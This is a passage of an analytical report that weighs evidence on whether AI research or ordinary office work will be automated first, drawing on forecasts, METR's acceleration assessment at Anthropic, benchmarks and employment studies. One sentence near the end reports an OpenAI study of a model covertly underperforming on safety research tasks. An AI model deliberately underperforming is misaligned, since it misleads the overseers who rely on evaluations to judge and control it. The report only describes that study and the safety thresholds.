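All the dates in that example concern capability, meaning what AI can do. Employers may adopt it later. In Jones's model, a laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a person does, so it would not adopt an AI system that needs $60 of computing to match $50 of human work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of zoologists. Some of their visual tasks are technically suitable for AI, but full automation would be uneconomic because the models are expensive to develop and people have to interpret the results.

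Other delays have little to do with cost or ability. Mollick notes that even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials still have to recruit patients and monitor them over time.

Demirer and colleagues give a rough idea of the gap. Human raters judged that language models could at least halve the time needed for 44% of the tasks on the government list, but the Claude data showed AI doing only 13%. Neither figure measures full automation. The ratings date from 2023 and the usage data from 2025. The usage data also cover only one company's system, so people may have been using others for some of the remaining tasks.

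Employment depends on demand as well as on what AI can do. Imas points out that if AI makes each worker ten times as productive and customers buy no more than before, a firm with ten workers needs only one. If lower prices lead customers to buy more than ten times as much, the firm hires more people. Job losses are therefore a poor measure of AI's abilities, and a forecast that compares AI's ability to do research with the number of accountants out of work is comparing capability in one field with employment in another.

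## Whether AI research or most other work is automated first

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can take over research, because research requires nearly every ability that those jobs do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). He expects AI to match people at AI research several years before it can match them at running mines, factories and laboratories. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of research and of other work.

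### Research as an unusually broad job

Epoch AI rejects the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". It argues that most of a scientist's tasks require skills such as keeping a long project on course, coordinating with other people, interpreting images or handling equipment, as well as the skills that suit a language model. People who expect science to be automated first tend to picture a scientist as someone who forms hypotheses, analyses data and writes code, all of which a language model is suited to.

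To show this, it took 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O*NET, a US occupational survey, and judged whether each could be done with abstract reasoning alone, meaning language, logic and mathematics, including writing reports and code. It judged abstract reasoning to be enough for six tasks, including writing journal articles, applying for grants and teaching. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies of disease. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug dosages was judged doable with abstract reasoning alone.

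Epoch AI calls these judgements guesses, and some could easily have been made differently. For example, it counted conferring with health departments as pure reasoning but planning a study as requiring more than reasoning. A more serious weakness is that the test suits the AI of early 2025 better than today's. By September 2026 the best models were about level with skilled generalists on agentic benchmarks, according to the four-axis version of the ECI, so they may now be able to do tasks that require more than reasoning.

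Epoch AI also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present. Epoch AI concluded that much of research involves physical work or advanced agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through many steps. GPT-4.5 may have misclassified individual tasks, but much laboratory science clearly requires physical work.

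Epoch AI infers from this that an AI able to do all of a researcher's work could already do most jobs. For example, an AI that can run a year-long drug study has to order supplies, manage a team, operate instruments and notice when a result looks wrong, so it could presumably process an insurance claim too.

The inference works if research requires everything that the other job does, at an equal or higher level, but not if the other job requires knowledge or habits that research doesn't teach. Xi and colleagues found weak transfer between simulated environments, which suggests that the inference can fail in this way. An AI that has learned to keep a research project on course may therefore need separate training to keep a construction project on course.

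### How AI research differs from medical science

A medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They divide the core tasks of AI research between two roles:

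| Research scientists | Research engineers |
|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | Writing code for experiments |
| Designing experiments | Watching for crashes |
| Interpreting unexpected results | Finding and fixing bugs |
| Choosing between research ideas | Making programs more efficient |
| Allocating computing power | Building simulated environments |
| Designing benchmarks | Collecting and generating data |

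A person can do all twelve tasks in this table at a computer, whereas at least three of the medical scientist's tasks require manual work. The physical part of Epoch AI's argument therefore mostly doesn't apply here. An AI could do everything in the table and still be unable to nurse a patient or mend a pipe, so it could automate AI research before most other work.

The rest of Epoch AI's argument applies to AI research much better. Toner and colleagues list three broad abilities that AI will probably need before it can automate most AI research:

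- completing tasks that take people months
- handling "messy" tasks, which have vague goals and results that are hard to measure
- picking up new facts and skills while working

They add that AI probably needs the same abilities to have a large effect on the wider world. If these are the last abilities AI needs to automate AI research, gaining them would also remove major obstacles to automating many office jobs. An office job that needs less of each ability could be automated before AI research.

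The answer also depends on the definition of AI research. Toner and colleagues include designing and manufacturing better hardware when it improves AI. On that definition, AI has not fully automated AI research until it can make chips without people, so the physical part of Epoch AI's argument applies again. Greenblatt uses a narrower definition, counting only the people at the leading AI company who can program or have done machine-learning research.

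### Where the money is

Epoch AI also argues that automating ordinary work would be worth more than automating research. It estimates that the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for formal research. It also estimates that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6% (a labour elasticity of 0.6), while 1% more research effort raises output by about a fifth as much.

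Research has historically made a similarly modest contribution to productivity growth. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Growth in capital per worker accounts for roughly half of that. Epoch AI attributes 0.2 percentage points to private research and about the same to public research, together about a fifth of the total. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

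Epoch AI accepts that such figures may miss the benefits of research to people who never paid for it. But it calculates that even if research drove all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, its elasticity would be only about 0.3, half that of labour.

These figures are better evidence about where AI will create the most value than about what it will automate first. A large wage bill is a reason to automate work, but it doesn't make the work easy to automate. The wage bill is also spread over hundreds of occupations, so if each needs its own training data, the reward for automating any one of them is much smaller than the total.

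Epoch AI adds that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, which weakens their incentive to automate it. This probably applies less to AI companies, since a company that automates its own research can sell better models sooner than its rivals. Developers' behaviour also suggests that they have a strong incentive to automate AI research. Reed's openly polemical essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) describes an industry that has converged on "the targeted pursuit of coding and AI research". Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

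### Training and automatic checking

The argument that AI research will be automated first starts with developers' focus on coding and research. This focus matters most if language models depend heavily on crystallised intelligence, as *what if llms are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes. Models would then become good at whatever their developers trained them on most, even if they remained poor at learning unfamiliar work.

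But training AI heavily on a field doesn't necessarily eliminate the need for people in it. Software engineering is the best test, because AI developers have focused on it for years. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

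A second argument for the AI-first view is that computers can check many of the results of AI research. Greenblatt explains that an AI can write tests for a program, run them, fix what fails and repeat the process for weeks. It may make many bad decisions, but the tests expose most of them before they do lasting harm. Developers can also use automatic checks as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to train AIs on these tasks.

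The effect on AI's capability profile is large. In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, but only if the results were easy to check and the tasks needed no new ideas. He thought these tasks were around 20 times as long as those the same models could complete in a more varied test set from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI.

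In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) extends the argument from software to research. He notes that an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. He concedes that AI has done better at the easily checked parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples, than at inventing new theories, but he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand something, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Working through a long list of plausible ideas would therefore be far more valuable to the company than to mathematicians.

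The comparison with mathematics works better for small experiments than for large ones. A computer can check a formal proof for almost nothing, but a company that wants to know whether a new design works at full scale may have to pay for a full-scale training run. Greenblatt himself thinks that most current AI research falls outside the category of cheap, easily checked work. His examples show where the boundary lies:

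| Work | Is it cheap and easy to check? |
|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification | Yes |
| Building a well-specified internal tool | Yes |
| Testing prompts against a good, cheap benchmark | Yes |
| Building practice environments for reinforcement learning | Unclear, because flaws are hard to spot |
| Speeding up many parts of a full-scale training run | No, because the checks need expensive experiments |

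Another objection is that someone has to turn vague goals into measures that a model can't game, which Cindy Wu argues is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist. His examples are how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly an AI masters a new video game, and whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

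Predicting unseen text is a useful measure because researchers can test small models on it after every change. The relativity test would be far less useful day to day because nearly every model would fail it, so researchers could not use it to tell which of twenty small changes was an improvement. Patel's stronger point is that general improvements show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, began as a better way to translate and turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images too.

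### Data and first users

AI companies also have unusually good access to data on their own work, such as how their researchers fix bugs. Toner and colleagues contrast this with the "last-mile" data that AI may need for each job elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work with customers, and some worked directly with farmers in Iowa during a project with the tractor maker John Deere. Toner and colleagues therefore think a company could conceivably automate AI research fully and still lack the data to use the resulting systems in other industries.

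However, the data are most plentiful for the smallest tasks. A company can let a model practise on huge numbers of bugs, but not on huge numbers of full-scale training runs. Greenblatt similarly thinks companies generally can't afford to do reinforcement learning on experiments that use as much computing as real research does, though he adds that skills learned on cheaper experiments might carry over without much difficulty. Experiments by Xi and colleagues give this some support, since training an agent on easy shopping tasks greatly improved its results on hard ones. Still, large and small training runs may differ in more ways than hard and easy shopping tasks do.

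Finally, according to Toner and colleagues, staff at the leading AI companies often use new models before the public can, and they know which tasks suit a model. One workshop participant had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

This advantage helps more with speeding up research than with fully automating it. When researchers give a model only the tasks that suit it, they are still doing an important part of the job. A fully automated laboratory would need AI to choose the tasks and to recognise when it was unsuited to one.

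### Choosing directions and judging results

The most serious objection to the AI-first case concerns the scientists' column in the table of research tasks. Greenblatt uses "taste" and "judgment" to mean the ability to make good decisions when the answer isn't straightforward. He thinks AI is quite bad at this in many fields, and that this ability is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to act on its own.

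In his own trials, he gave a team of AI agents one to two hours of written guidance and let them work almost unaided. On two large, easily checked software projects, they did work that would have taken people 3 to 12 months. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised, they made progress that would have taken people between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. These are one person's estimates from a few undisclosed tasks, but the gap is large.

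Greenblatt thought in early 2026 that AI was at least several years from matching the research taste of the best experts, at the rate it was then improving. He also thinks much of AI progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a lot. That is a good argument for a large acceleration but a weaker one for full automation, because people would still provide the ideas and some of the judgement.

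Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects this division of labour to last. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering for large computer clusters. He thinks this will make experiments much easier to run and good ideas more valuable, but won't make the models dramatically different in nature.

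Patel doubts that AI research needs especially deep ideas. His example is the transformer, invented in 2017. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, one of its main ingredients. A researcher he spoke to argues that the field could have invented it two years earlier. On this view, an AI with wide knowledge and endless patience could find such combinations without much research taste.

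But the right combination is much easier to recognise in hindsight. In 2015 it was one of many that researchers could have tried. An AI that can test all of them needs little foresight, while one that can test only five needs a lot. How much taste AI research requires therefore depends partly on how many resources each experiment takes.

Even if judgement is the last obstacle to automating AI research, other work won't necessarily be automated first, because lawyers, managers and teachers need judgement too. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) expects people to hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task and keep the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He applies this to most jobs that involve thinking, so it would delay automation in both AI research and much of the rest of the economy. He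 therefore argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The need for judgement is a reason to expect other jobs to be automated before AI research only if those jobs need less of it.

### What each argument needs from the general factor

Epoch AI's argument holds only if abilities are general within a single AI, so that an AI good enough for research is also good enough for insurance office work. This resembles Burnham's "deep" world of one underlying ability. Research must also require more of that ability than ordinary jobs do.

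Greenblatt's argument depends on AI capabilities being uneven. He expects the AI that automates AI research to have a capability profile unlike a human's, with enormous amounts of relevant training making up for a weaker ability to learn unfamiliar things. Such an AI might outperform people at AI research but learn a particular firm's bookkeeping more slowly than a new accountant would. Greenblatt also suspects that taste doesn't currently generalise well between fields, which would help keep the profile uneven.

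Strong correlations between benchmarks don't favour either side, because a strength or weakness that all models share can change which work is automated first without changing the correlations. For instance, if every developer trains heavily on research tasks, AI research could be automated first even if it is the harder job. Evidence that training in AI research makes a model better at accounting would favour Epoch AI, as would evidence that accounting is easier for an AI with no special training in either.

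### The forecasts and what they compare

Greenblatt defines full automation of AI research as the point at which firing all the people who do it would slow progress by only about 5%. In March 2026 he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from around 15%, though he warns that his numbers are unstable. He gave a slightly higher chance, 30%, to "parity", the point at which a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. People might still contribute a good deal at parity.

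| Milestone | Greenblatt's median | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | Early 2030 |
| Parity in the industries and sciences that AI depends on | Late 2034 | Mid 2032 |

Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, devised the parity measure. The second milestone includes mining, construction and manufacturing, and Greenblatt's version adds everything needed to win a war. Both forecasters expect AI research to be automated first, but they compare it with work that includes some of the hardest physical tasks in the economy.

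Forecasts from November 2026 put the automation of AI research much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They had revised their view mainly because of METR's new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. AI could meet this high standard while people still had something to add. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

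*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together one of those forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, and a more sceptical researcher, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. They disagreed most about whether AI could keep improving itself rapidly on a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over three years. Someone could share his doubts and still expect AI research to be among the first jobs automated.

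| Source | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All research, including laboratory science | A large share of jobs in many industries |
| Greenblatt | AI research at the leading company | Industry, other sciences and war |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research | All white-collar work |
| Patel | AI research | Every field, at the level of the best experts |

In Epoch AI's forecast, much of ordinary work is automated before research in general. In the other three, AI research is automated before all work in some very broad category is. All four could be right, because AI might automate most clerical jobs first, then AI research, and later surgery, chemistry and mining.

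The order is least clear between AI research and the easier half of computer work, and most of these forecasts don't address it. Patel comes closest in his reply to critics, where he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, since a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. He expects AI with such narrow abilities to master AI research because the field has so many measurable results. But plenty of office work has measurable results too. A program can check whether accounts balance or whether an invoice matches an order, so ease of checking alone doesn't show that AI research will be automated before bookkeeping.

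### Evidence that could separate the two orders

Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about how automation would unfold both inside and outside AI companies. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities. In an "explosion", AI does more and more of the research, the resulting progress removes each bottleneck, and human involvement falls towards zero. In a "fizzle", AI also does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating. Under Amdahl's law, a few tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace of progress. In the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of human work.

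The last two are the most compatible with other work being automated first, because people remain essential to AI research. If researchers keep taking on new kinds of work, even an AI that could do all of today's research tasks would not fully automate the job.

The participants found it hard to agree on what would settle the matter. In 2025, for example, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed it.

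Benchmarks could help if they covered the whole job. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, rising from engineering to running experiments, producing ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of benchmarks for the first two levels but none for the top two. They also warn that there may be little evidence of progress at the top until shortly before full automation.

The workshop's indicators mostly concern how automated AI research has become. To learn about the order, observers would have to compare them with the same kinds of evidence from other occupations. The two arguments lead to different expectations:

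| Indicator | If AI research goes first | If most other computer work goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research ideas and strategy | AI does well while it still fails at many ordinary office jobs | AI does badly even after it has mastered most office jobs |
| Data that AI needs to learn a new occupation | A lot, so each occupation takes separate effort | Little, so many occupations follow quickly |
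| Work that AI companies still give to people | Less and less, including the choice of experiments | Mostly choosing directions and judging results |
| Hiring | AI companies stop hiring researchers before other employers cut office staff | Other employers cut office staff while AI companies still hire researchers |

Hiring is the easiest of these for outsiders to observe, but it may be the least reliable. Toner and colleagues point out that if automation moves quickly, AI could sideline researchers before their employers change hiring or firing. The size of the tasks that companies give to AI, and how often a person has to step in, would be more informative. But companies publish these figures voluntarily and unevenly, and have some incentive to choose the ones that attract investors.

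## How far AI has automated AI research and other work

By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at at least one leading AI company, and it could do more than half of a broad set of office tasks well enough for a manager to accept. People were still essential to both kinds of work. The figures for AI research and office work are hard to compare because they measure different things. AI research looks more automated in some comparisons and less automated in others.

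### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a news site, describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

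METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
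| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

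The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could instead see steady progress apart from a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived.

Lewis's objection to the ECI applies here too, because with a different curve the doubling could become a smaller or larger change. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

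Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, although the statement sounds like a claim about AI ability in general. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

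### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It also thinks that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

An 80% share of the acceleration is a smaller share of the total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. On this simple reading, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

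New training methods can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up relative to a steady trend since 2023. The best explanation was that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers were already building reasoning models well before October 2025, so METR's comparison partly accounts for their effect. But another such method could produce the same rise in scores as AI-assisted research, so researchers cannot identify the cause from the scores alone.

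METR had other evidence, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

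Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure, and there are some reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, although a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result did not simply match their hopes or assumptions.

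### What a doubling implies for researchers

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment, and the views are her own.

The first step separates the two sources of progress, which are more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms have to improve three times as fast:

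0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

The second step separates the two things that researchers need to improve algorithms, which are their own labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula gives

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

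With the same computing power, making research go two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now speeds up their labour about tenfold, as if each researcher could do ten days of thinking, reading and typing in one day.

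Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her estimate. But self-reports are weak evidence, and her calculation magnifies any error in its starting figure. If the overall pace had become 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and AI had caused all of the increase, algorithms would be improving 1.8 times as fast and the labour speed-up would be about 3.2 times, before any adjustment for harder discoveries.

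Even a tenfold speed-up would not mean that AI had fully automated the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

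Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

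METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 could matter under a policy with a fixed threshold, but the measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish them.

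At the start of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and METR's assessment is better evidence of how much AI was already contributing. Cotra reads that assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

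### A different answer from Google DeepMind

*Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to the article, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

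The 88% figure does not measure how much work was left for humans. A person contributes to a change whether they spend a minute correcting an AI's plan or a day rewriting its code. Faster coding also does not necessarily speed up the whole process, because Amdahl's law limits the gain if researchers still have to wait for experiments or decisions.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more positive a month later. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

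AI's contribution may have grown between the two statements. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant that AI helps with parts of the work, which the October report acknowledged. The steady capability index is better evidence about the overall pace of research than an executive's remark in an interview.

AI may speed up research by different amounts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But each company measured progress on its own index, so some of the measured difference could come from the benchmarks they chose.

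### Tests of research skills

*AI R&D Automation*, an online summary, collects results on benchmarks of research tasks up to early 2026.

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce published research | 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Do well in 75 machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (o1) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
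| PostTrainBench | Improve small models through further training | | 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions tuned by people |

AI did best when someone else had already made the main decisions. To reproduce a paper, a model has to install software, run the code and read the results, but the paper already specifies the question and the method. On PostTrainBench, a model has to decide how to train another model, and the best systems scored only about half as well as people.

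Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these results probably understate what AI can now do. The near-perfect score on CORE-Bench also leaves little room to measure further progress. CORE-Bench does not test the ability to decide which papers are worth reproducing, which a laboratory needs from its staff.

### Ordinary text-based tasks

The survey by Mertens and colleagues, which found the "rising tide" pattern, is the broadest of these studies of work outside AI research. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each of 6,648 job tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. Workers with relevant experience then rated each answer from 1 to 9, based on how a hypothetical manager would judge it.

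| Rating | Meaning | Answers with at least this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient: usable without edits and meets the minimum requirements | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's, without edits | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's, without edits | 27% |

An answer rated from 4 to 6 was useful but needed editing, so AI helped with the task without automating it. The headline success rate of 60% uses the lowest standard in the table. If automation means doing a task at least as well as the person AI replaces, 49.7% is the more relevant figure. Both figures average in old and small models, so the best models do better.

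Success rates varied by field, from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical activities, and the models produced only text, so the second figure does not measure the ability to carry out repairs. A model might write a good maintenance schedule, for instance, but a person would have to do the work.

Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length, while larger models had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks. Progress over time was therefore broad across these tasks, which is consistent with either a rising general ability or many separate skills improving at once.

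The survey has two important limits as evidence about jobs. The workers judged what a manager would accept, but no manager had to rely on the answers. The models also received a written description of each task, but an employee often has to find out what the task is, ask for missing information and notice when the instructions are wrong.

### Finished work and whole projects

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, compares AI models' finished work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, expert judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of comparisons.

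The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on entire freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects well enough for a reasonable client to accept the work.

Both results are more than a year old and do not show what the best models can do now, but comparing them is still useful because the models tested were about the same age. AI seemed close to matching professionals on one benchmark but able to replace almost none of their work on the other. Each GDPval task is a single piece of work that comes with detailed instructions and the necessary files, while many freelance projects combine several kinds of work, so a model can do most of the parts well and still fail the whole project.

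### Adoption and employment

Even where AI can do a task, people may not use it. R&D World reports Microsoft's estimate that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. This estimate doesn't measure how much work AI does for each person, so someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an email counts the same as someone who gives it most of their job.

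The evidence on employment is mixed, and the two best-known large studies predate the models of 2026. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records up to 2024 and found essentially no effect of AI chatbots on workers' pay or hours.

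Both results can be right. A firm may hire fewer beginners long before it dismisses experienced staff, and an average over all workers could hide that change. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared occupations with different exposure to AI, but something else that affected the same occupations could also have contributed to the result. Neither study shows that AI had taken over whole occupations.

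### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

These studies measure different quantities, and a high value of one does not imply a high value of another.

| Quantity | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success on separate tasks | 60% of answers minimally sufficient | Whether AI can do a whole job |
| Overall speed-up | About 2 times at Anthropic, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI | Whether people are still needed |
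| Code changes that need a person | About 88% at Google DeepMind | How much work the person does |
| People who use AI | 17.8% of working-age people | How much of their work AI does |

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. If every project needs the same mixture of coding and other work, Amdahl's law implies that research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast. If the researcher can instead use extra code to make up for less of the other work, for example by testing more ideas and planning each one less carefully, research could become √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. In both cases, AI may write nearly all the code while the company keeps all its researchers.

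How fast progress appears depends on the measure, even within a single study. Mertens and colleagues describe the same progress in three ways. Success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Task length doubled so quickly because success rates were only about 2 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. Models gained 2 points in less than three months, which was enough for a newer model to do tasks twice as long as an older one could at the same success rate.

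A model may also do less than it can, a problem that OpenAI described in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

### What the evidence says about the order

Neither AI research nor office work in general was fully automated by late 2026, and which looks closer depends on the figures compared. Office work looks closer if 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind need a person while only 40% of answers to office tasks fall short of minimal sufficiency. But the first figure covers changes to a working company's software, while the second covers single answers to tasks chosen because a language model could help with them.

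Other figures suggest that AI has changed AI research more than other work. METR found evidence that AI had substantially raised the pace of a whole research organisation, whereas the employment studies found either no clear effect or a fall in employment among young workers in some occupations. This comparison is also unfair, because employment can stay the same while output rises. None of the studies of other work measures how much faster an accounting firm or an insurer operates with AI.

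The evidence suggests that AI can greatly accelerate AI research before it replaces most office workers, which counts against the view that broad automation will come first. The evidence is still consistent with Epoch AI's narrower claim that AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work.

AI companies get early access to new models, which could also explain part of the difference. Their work may speed up sooner even if the same models could help accountants just as much. To separate ability from adoption, researchers could give AI complete projects from an AI laboratory and from other employers, with the same access to files and tools. They could then record how many projects AI finished without help and how many hours people had to spend on the rest.

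## Whether automated AI research would close the remaining gaps

If AI takes over AI research while it is still poor at other work, it can start to fix its own weaknesses. Greenblatt expects AI to exceed people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after it fully automates AI research. Tom Reed thinks AI won't gain most of the remaining abilities until businesses across the economy use it. They disagree mainly about whether AI can learn a job without doing it for real customers. In either case, a shortage of computing power could slow progress.

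### Reed's argument from practice

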